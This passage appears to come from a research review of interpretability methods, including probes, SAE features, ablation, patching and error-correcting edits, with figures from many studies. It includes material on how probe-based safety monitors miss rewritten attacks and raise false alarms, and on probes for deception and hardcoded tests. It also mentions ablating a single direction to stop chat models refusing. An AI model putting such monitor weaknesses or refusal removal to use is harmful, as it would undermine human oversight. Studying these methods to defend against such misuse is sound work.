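| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe works reasonably well on short prompts, so testing it only on those would hide its problem with long ones. The selected probe fixes this problem but still misses over 40% of the rewritten attacks. The linear probe with a running average catches many more of those attacks but flags over one in eight harmless long prompts.

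The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about 70 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe to classify the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower overall error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error rates are highly uncertain.

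*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports similar results for Claude. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

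AUROC would not reveal most of these problems. It measures how well a probe ranks cases in one dataset, but an alarm also needs a threshold that still works when the data changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a study in which a score of 0.998 did not show that a monitor had identified malicious content. In another study, intervening when a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 raised a warning could make an agent less successful.

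### Forecasting GPT-2's mistakes

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested whether features can forecast GPT-2 small's behavior on indirect object identification, the task from Munigety's experiment. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly.

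Among the SAE features that were more active before failures, the strongest had an average strength of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Neuronpedia labels this feature as references to cryptographic keys, with a label score of 96 out of 100. It was active when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects.

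An even simpler forecast would be to predict failure whenever the prompt contains the word "keys". The word appears in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

$$\frac{42 \times 236 + \tfrac{1}{2}(42 \times 3 + 19 \times 236)}{61 \times 239} = 0.838$$

The other scores in the table are Moghadasi and Ghaderi's, from classifiers tested on prompts they had not been trained on.

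| Information used to forecast failure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt contains "keys" | 0.838 |
| The strongest SAE feature | 0.839 |
| The 100 strongest SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| The raw activation | 0.929 |

The single feature did no better than the word, and the 100 features did no better than the raw activation. The differences among the last three scores are well within the variation between test runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ranked the features using all 300 prompts, including those later used for testing, which, if anything, favors the SAE.

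The feature forecast the model's behavior, but only by detecting a word in the input. It doesn't seem to cause the failures, because GPT-2 answered 3 of the 45 "keys" prompts correctly with the feature and 2 without it. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, GPT-2 still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts, but the feature from the original run never ranked first. Without the "keys" prompts, only 5 features clearly distinguished failures from successes, down from 146. That left 19 failures, too few to show how well features forecast GPT-2's other mistakes.

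### Forecasting an answer before it begins

GPT-2 always chose its most likely token in that experiment, so its answers were fixed. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The number of requests a server processes together can also affect the answer. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing that number changed the first token of 2.1% of answers at the 16-bit precision tested. By the twentieth token, 25% of the paired answers differed. Probes applied to the prompt gave stable results, but probes applied to the answer could give different results because the answer had changed.

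He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, therefore forecast what a model's answers will be like on average. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. They then trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict the average of these from the activations on the prompt alone. For prompt $i$, let $\bar{A}_i$ be the true average and $\hat{\mu}_i$ the forecast, and let $\bar{A}$ be the average over all prompts. The accuracy is

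$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{\mu}_i - \bar{A}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\bar{A}_i - \bar{A}\|^2}$$

A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it always predicts the overall average. On new prompts from the same collection of chats, the main neural network scored 0.87 and a simpler linear forecast scored 0.78. On two datasets unlike the training data, the network scored 0.73 and 0.68, and the linear forecast scored 0.61 and 0.50.

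Activations are only a step toward behavior, so He and Jiralerspong also tested whether the forecasts could predict self-harm content, deception and other unwanted behavior. They trained probes to recognize these in real answers and applied the probes to the forecasts. This predicted all four groups of behavior better than working directly from the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. The forecasting method may have an advantage because it learns from hundreds of thousands of prompts without behavior labels, whereas the direct method needs a label for every example.

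The forecasts may depend less on the model's internal workings than this suggests. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted Qwen3.5's answers almost as well as Qwen3.5's own activations did ($R^2$ of 0.81 versus 0.86, both with 100,000 training prompts). For Gemma 4, made by a different company, the scores were 0.82 and 0.85. Much of what the metamodel predicts is probably information any capable model would get from the prompt, such as the topic and format of a suitable answer.

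He and Jiralerspong did not use SAEs. Their results are a standard that forecasts based on SAE features would have to meet.

### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have mostly failed at tasks they are not suited to, namely detection and steering. Those tasks start with an already chosen concept, such as whether a text mentions dogs, and SAEs are at a disadvantage because they lose information. But a linear probe can't be trained until someone names a concept, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidates. SAEs should therefore be more useful for finding, for example, which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline.

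In one of their main examples, Movva and colleagues used SAE features to find concepts that predict clicks on headlines and partisanship in speeches to Congress. These are forecasts of what people do, so they show that SAEs can help to study text, but not that features can forecast a language model's outputs. In the other main example, which is closer to that goal, Anthropic researchers used features to find which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

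Kantamneni and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether SAE features help find flaws in datasets. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority answer differed from the label about 25% of the time. Another feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a period.

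Ordinary probes could reveal both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. The SAE was more convenient, because its features already had labels and examples, and it could separate several patterns that a single probe would mix together. It was also more accurate in one case, the grammar sentences with wrong labels, where the single feature did considerably better than a probe trained on those labels, probably because the SAE had not been trained on them.

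### What a readable forecast adds

A feature that is only as accurate as an ordinary probe can still help people decide what to investigate. In the GPT-2 experiment, a probe on the raw activation could have produced the same warnings as the 100 features. But the label about cryptographic keys led Moghadasi and Ghaderi to the word "keys", and anyone using the same test can now check its results separately for each object.

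The label also misled them at first into supposing that GPT-2 was confusing door keys with encryption keys, and that this confusion disrupted its answer. The ablation did not support that explanation. A feature can also predict accurately but have the wrong label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although it was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone investigating a warning from that feature would need to read the texts that activate it as well as its label.

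The methods often differ in accuracy. On held-out data, Tatsat and Shater's SAE probes correctly classified whether an agent needed a tool 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, while probes on raw activations scored 81.8% and 81.0%. On a new benchmark, the SAE probe scored 2.9 points higher than the raw-activation probe for GPT-OSS and 4.2 points lower for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because a bank's auditors may need to know what triggered a warning.

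How much the auditors would learn depends on the features. Some of the strongest features for GPT-OSS were labeled as numbers, measurements, and legal and formal language. These labels don't explain why the agent needs a tool, but they suggest checking whether the probe still flags requests that are full of numbers and need no tool.

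## Does the model use the information that a probe reads?

An accurate probe may be enough to give a warning, but not to explain or change the model's answers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The cats run across the yard". A probe on the activation just before "run" might correctly classify the subject as plural, but the model might have chosen "run" over "runs" for some other reason.

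### When the probe has learned the task itself

An accurate probe may not even show that the activation represents the property, because the probe may have learned the task during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes for parts of speech, which give each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag. The more a probe's accuracy on the real tags exceeds its accuracy on the random ones, the less memorization can explain its success.

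Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes seem equally good on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. When they shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right but only 80.6% of the random ones.

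The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%). But the accuracy gap between real and random tags was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompting-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right. Under that assumption, this score would make it the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain information about the word, so a good score on the control task may partly reflect what is in the activation.

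Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a way to test this: remove a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. They used BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and edited its activations just before it made a prediction. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

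1. Train a linear probe to read the property.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can explain the earlier drop.

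Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table gives percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
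| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell when the information was removed, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well. For example, a probe for the start of a phrase did 26 points better than guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt performance. Removing information about named entities lowered performance by 11 points, even though the probe for it did only 7 points better than guessing.

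The phrase result applies only to this point in the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

### Removing all of it and nothing else

For grammatical role, removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing the property. INLP had removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which left almost nothing for the model to use. The 87-point drop is therefore weak evidence that BERT needs grammatical roles in particular.

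*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, removing random directions now lowered word accuracy more than removing grammatical roles or detailed parts of speech. The paper also tested Mean Projection, which removes only one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. For the 41 grammatical roles, this lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

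Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how well an edit meets both requirements. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Separate validation probes, which play no part in the edit, estimate both. If a property has $k$ possible values and $\delta$ is the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and equal probabilities for every value, then the completeness of a removal is

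$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

Suppose someone edits an activation to remove information about whether a subject is singular or plural, but a validation probe still gives plural a probability of 0.9. This is 0.4 away from 0.5, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does with its ratings, because an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and one that destroys the activation can have perfect completeness.

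One experiment tested edits on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door". An edit should change whether the model treats "boy" as singular (completeness) without affecting how it treats "keys" (selectivity). In the last layer, INLP, which removes the distinction between singular and plural, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes to switch singular to plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

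INLP's low completeness may partly result from how it is measured. Every English subject in the data is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations that lack grammatical number, and their confident predictions on such activations may not mean much. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation. The problem is a reason to prefer switching a property over removing it when both are possible.

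### Splitting a truth probe into features

Removing a property shows whether the model needs it, but not which SAE features matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, true and false statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False". The probe still separated true statements from false ones in layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

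The experiment had four steps:

1. Rank an SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's weights $w$, using $|w^\top d_i|$.
2. Rank the same features by how sensitive the output is to each one. If $M$ is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", the sensitivity is the average of $|\partial M / \partial z_i|$.
3. Form three groups of equal size: shared features, which rank high on both lists; probe-only features, which rank high only for alignment; and random features.
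4. Ablate each group, then count how many answers flip and measure how much the probe's own reading changes.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100. That is still more than chance, which would produce fewer than one shared feature in the top 100.

Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large groups of probe-only features flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe's reading changed more when probe-only features were ablated (a relative change of 0.24) than when shared ones were (0.05). The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not broken its replies.

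The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only features, 12.2% compared with 8.5%, but ranking and testing on the same data seems to have exaggerated the difference.

### Why alignment is a poor guide

The alignment ranking doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature adds $z_i\,w^\top d_i$ to the probe's reading, so if its strength $z_i$ is zero, it adds nothing however well it aligns, and ablating it does nothing. The probe-only features may therefore be inactive, so they aren't clear evidence that the model stores information it doesn't use.

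Tiwari and colleagues tested a method that takes strength into account by selecting a small set of features whose actual contributions reproduce the probe's reading. The table compares removing sets of 16 features with removing the whole probe direction.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
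| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Taking activity into account nearly tripled the flips, from 6.1% to 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction. This set also changed the probe's reading the most. So one set of features can affect both the probe and the answer, although the comparison of shared and probe-only features might suggest that features affecting one are opposed to features affecting the other. The model uses at least some of what this probe reads, but the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify that part.

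Inactivity can explain at most part of this result, though. Ablating the 16 most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, so some of the aligned features must have been quite active and still had little effect on the answers.

The sensitivity ranking did no better on its own, probably for similar reasons. It measures the effect per unit of strength, so a feature can rank high without being active. It also drops the sign of the effect, so the top features may push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Guo and colleagues' gradient estimate avoids both problems because it multiplies the gradient by the planned edit.

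The method also depends on the SAE capturing what the probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a second probe, which detects code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction error contained 74% of that probe's signal. Ablating the aligned features flipped about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. Measuring how much of a probe's signal is in the reconstruction error before using the method would show whether the SAE's features can explain the probe at all.

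### Truth or the word "True"?

Because the probe detects truth, its causal features might make the model more or less honest. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These figures imply that about 74 of the 90 changes made a correct answer wrong, while the other 16 or so corrected a wrong one.

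The 86 to 4 ratio is partly due to the model answering "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, which left few "False" answers to flip. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which is still a shift toward "False", but a much less lopsided one than the raw counts suggest.

Tiwari and colleagues say that removing the features pushes the model toward "False" because the features supply evidence for "True". That explanation fits a feature that represents truth, but it also fits one that only promotes the answer "True". Asking the model whether each statement is *false* would help separate the two, because a true statement would then need a different answer. The experiment shows that the features influence the answer, but not that they represent the model's judgment of what is true. It also covers only one layer of one model.

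### Three kinds of selective feature

A feature is selective if it is active for one concept and for little else. Munigety suggests that such features fall into three regimes:

- **Selective and causal:** Ablating the feature changes the model's behavior a lot. Munigety's examples include the single direction that earlier researchers removed to stop chat models from refusing requests.
- **Selective but inert:** Ablating the feature changes nothing, because the model relies on information stored elsewhere or in another form.
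- **Intermediate:** Ablating the feature has the expected effect, but a small one, because the feature is one of several contributors.

The name features in GPT-2 small are intermediate, since ablating one lowered the model's preference for that name by only about a fifth and barely affected prompts about other names. Munigety expects most features in large language models to be like this. The evidence so far comes from one task in a small model, using a small SAE trained on 2,000 prompts for the same task.

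Munigety compared the selectivity of ten name features with the effect of ablating each one and found a correlation of −0.56, meaning that more selective features tended to have smaller effects. With only ten features, this could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.09$). The two most selective features had the smallest effects, but the least selective one had the third smallest. These results don't support ranking features by selectivity, but they also don't establish that selective features have smaller effects.

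How much the model uses a feature can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Munigety reworded sentences like "John gave a drink to" as "it was John who handed a drink to". The features remained almost as active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A monitor based on the "Sid" feature would still work on the reworded sentences, but an attempt to control the model with it would mostly fail.

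### When ablation misses a cause

A feature can look inert because the test missed its effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the example of an activation that stores the same yes-or-no answer in two numbers, much like the pair of equal numbers in Guo and colleagues' argument. If a researcher ablates the number that the probe reads, the original probe fails, but a new one can read the answer from the other number. If the model uses that other number, its behavior doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the answer. If the model uses the ablated number, it fails even though the answer is still available in the activation.

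Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every ablation. If the new probe works as well as the old one, the ablation has not removed the information, and neither a large effect nor a null result shows whether the model needs it.

Jiang tested whether networks use the information a probe reads by ablating the probe's direction in small four-layer networks of five types. The tasks included tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of digits was odd or even, and tracking a series of reorderings. After ablation, the networks lost no more than 4.9% of their accuracy above chance. These null results must be false negatives. The network computes its answer from the last layer, so that layer must contain the information it needs, and the probes were most accurate there.

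Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, this reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%, so the indiscriminate damage that INLP did to BERT doesn't explain this result.

The more thorough test has limits too. On a third task, counting nested brackets, removing 100 random directions eliminated up to 64% of the accuracy above chance, so Jiang had to compare the methods at 32 directions instead. In larger pretrained models, INLP usually reached its limit of 256 directions before the probes failed. INLP also removes only information that a linear probe can read. In one run on the odd-or-even task, a new probe did no better than chance after the removal, but the network still solved the task perfectly well, apparently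 using information that linear probes couldn't find.

A new probe at the ablated layer also can't detect a backup that becomes active in a later layer. Some parts of a language model are normally inactive on a task but take over when another part fails. Such backups may be one reason GPT-2 still usually chose the right name after Munigety ablated fifteen name features.

### When an edit creates a cause

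An intervention can also produce the expected effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If the output changes to match the first run, researchers often conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information.

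That conclusion can be wrong, as Lamsiyah and colleagues' toy model showed. In the general case that Makelov and colleagues describe, the copied direction is a mixture of two others:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later layers. The activation along the dormant direction can change the output but is normally the same for both inputs. Patching along $v$ uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

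Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the same name task. They trained a direction to make the model choose the wrong name when patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order. They looked for it in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier research had found contributes little to the task. This part expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later layers.

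Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 46.7%. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 numbers increased the lead by 8%. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the weights of this part of the model with random ones, so such an effect is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

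The method can also find a direction that the model uses. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching along a trained direction reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching only the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can read reduced the lead by 127.5%, and patching the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%. All three results indicate that the residual stream contained the information at that point.

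Other researchers dispute that the misleading cases involve dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a check that doesn't depend on who is right, which is to compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}$$

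A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest counteracts it. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, patching along a direction trained on the last activation of a small Qwen model changed the model's verdict on a movie review three times as much as patching the whole activation. Patching the rest of the activation too would have canceled about two-thirds of that change. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of making the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even Makelov and colleagues' good direction has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

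The same caution applies to Khorasani and colleagues' method, which doesn't use a probe but edits an activation to make "run" more likely than "runs". In the last layer, the edit depends only on the model's output weights for the two words. The edit can control the verb well, but that doesn't show that the model normally chooses the verb by checking whether the subject is plural.

SAE training doesn't reward a feature for changing the output, so SAE features should be less prone to this problem than trained directions. But researchers can reintroduce the problem by choosing features for their effect on the output. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more of their shared features, the percentage of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when they ablated all 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer the other way, so the 27% for 54 features is higher than the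 10% for the full set.

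## Can a feature that predicts an error be used to correct it?

When Tiwari and colleagues ablated their truth features, about 74 of the 90 answers that changed went from right to wrong. An edit can therefore change a model's answers and still be useless for correcting them, because a correction has to push wrong answers toward the right one and leave right answers alone.

The second requirement is demanding because a good model has many more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong, and an edit corrects a share $c$ of those but breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

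$$\Delta = \varepsilon c - (1 - \varepsilon)\,b$$

A feature that predicts errors could help by showing when to intervene, even if something else does the correcting. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and an edit corrects 20% of the wrong answers but breaks 5% of the right ones. Applying the edit to every answer lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If a feature can flag a group of answers of which 60% are wrong, applying the same edit only to that group raises the group's accuracy by 10 points. Most researchers have tested the more ambitious idea of changing the predictive feature itself.

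### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea on Gemma 3 1B and 4B, two small Google models. They used eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions, and varied the prompt format and the order of the options. Classifiers trained on SAE features at the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, with averages for individual datasets ranging from 0.630 to 0.865.

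Like the "keys" feature in GPT-2, some of these features might predict errors only because they respond to something superficial, in this case perhaps the letter of the correct option. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave each feature four artifact scores, which measure how much its activity depends on the correct option's letter, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four. This filter is strict, since 59% of all features would fail if the four scores were unrelated.

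After this and other filters, 2,205 of 81,304 candidates remained. The researchers took the 300 with the best predictive record, estimated how strongly each pushes the model toward the right or wrong letter, and kept 55. They then removed each feature or changed its strength on test prompts where it was most active. In the table, each edit of one feature on one prompt counts separately. The margin is the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

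| Features edited | Where | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

Editing the selected features in the question and options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, so the selected features seem to have some advantage. But editing them also made 36 right answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. The average effect on the margin was close to zero because shifts toward and away from the right answer canceled out.

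Even the advantage over random features depends on whether corrections are counted by edit or by combination of feature and prompt. Each feature was tried on each prompt with five different edits. The selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8. The selected features therefore corrected an answer in 0.17% of combinations, and the random features in 0.14%.

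The models' confidence helps explain why so few answers changed. In more than 90% of the errors, the model gave its wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. The correct letter had at most 30%, so it trailed by at least $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ logits. An edit that moves the margin by 0.187 is too small to change those answers.

### Features with a larger effect

Larger effects on the logits don't solve the problem. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe a method for detecting factual errors before a model finishes its answer. It looks for features that should favor a wrong answer over the right one, using the score

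$$C_i = z_i\, d_i^{\top}\,(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $u$ is the direction that raises a token's logit at the end of the model. A feature gets a high score if it is strongly active and its direction points toward the wrong token and away from the right one. A classifier then uses the 100 highest-scoring features to predict errors.

Chen and colleagues describe these features as "not merely correlated with hallucination, but mechanistically responsible" for errors. The score alone can't show that the features cause errors because, like the logit lens, it skips the later layers. None of the method's three stages edits a feature and measures the effect.

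Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to their own models and layers. The method's features predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.775, but sets of 100 randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. Almost any large set of features contains enough information to predict these errors, so predicting them well does little to show which features are responsible. Of the 711 features that the classifiers used, 95.5% failed the artifact test in every setting where they were selected.

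Editing these features at the last token changed the margin by an average of 1.76 in either direction, more than seven times as much as editing random ones. But the 3,650 edits corrected only 5 answers and made 9 correct answers wrong. They corrected 0.332% of wrong answers, about the same as the 0.347% for random features at that position. The net effect on the margin was also in the wrong direction, an average decrease of 0.275.

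The HalluSAE features were typically active on 58% of prompts and the random features on about 0.13%, so the two groups differ in more than how they were chosen. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also skipped the original method's search for the most informative layers. Their result shows that a large effect on the logits doesn't guarantee that a feature can correct errors, but their test isn't a direct replication of HalluSAE.

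### Missed medical hazards

A study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*, closely resembles the invented hospital chatbot example. They gave language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each one contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

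Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- **Concept steering:** They changed 20 named concepts in Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model from the company Guide Labs.
- **SAE steering:** They raised the 20 features most associated with hazards in a middle layer of Qwen to their average strength on correctly detected hazards, or to twice that.
- **Activation patching:** They calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards in layer 22, and added it to the activation at the last token.
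- **Truthfulness separator vector:** They did the same in layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

The last two methods apply the same formula at adjacent layers, so they are better seen as two versions of one method. The table includes the controls.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
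| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but realistic value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: SAE features raised, either strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
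| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The strongest version of the separator vector is the only clear candidate for a useful correction. It fixed 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the detected ones. But Basu and colleagues calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they didn't have time to test a random direction at strength 10. These percentages also cover only the hazards. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would fix every missed hazard and lose none, so the false alarms on the 256 harmless cases matter just as much.

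### How much did the model know?

Basu and colleagues describe their result as a 53-point gap between what Qwen knows and what it does. They get this number by subtracting Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but these are different kinds of measurement. Both can be scored on accuracy, and the probe got 96% of the 400 cases right, while Qwen got 70%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the replies were scored. A reply counted as detecting a hazard only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which didn't match the list. A refined list raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had probably detected 40 of the 79 hazards scored as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering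 results because the same list was used before and after steering. But if steering only changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider", the reply could still count as corrected.

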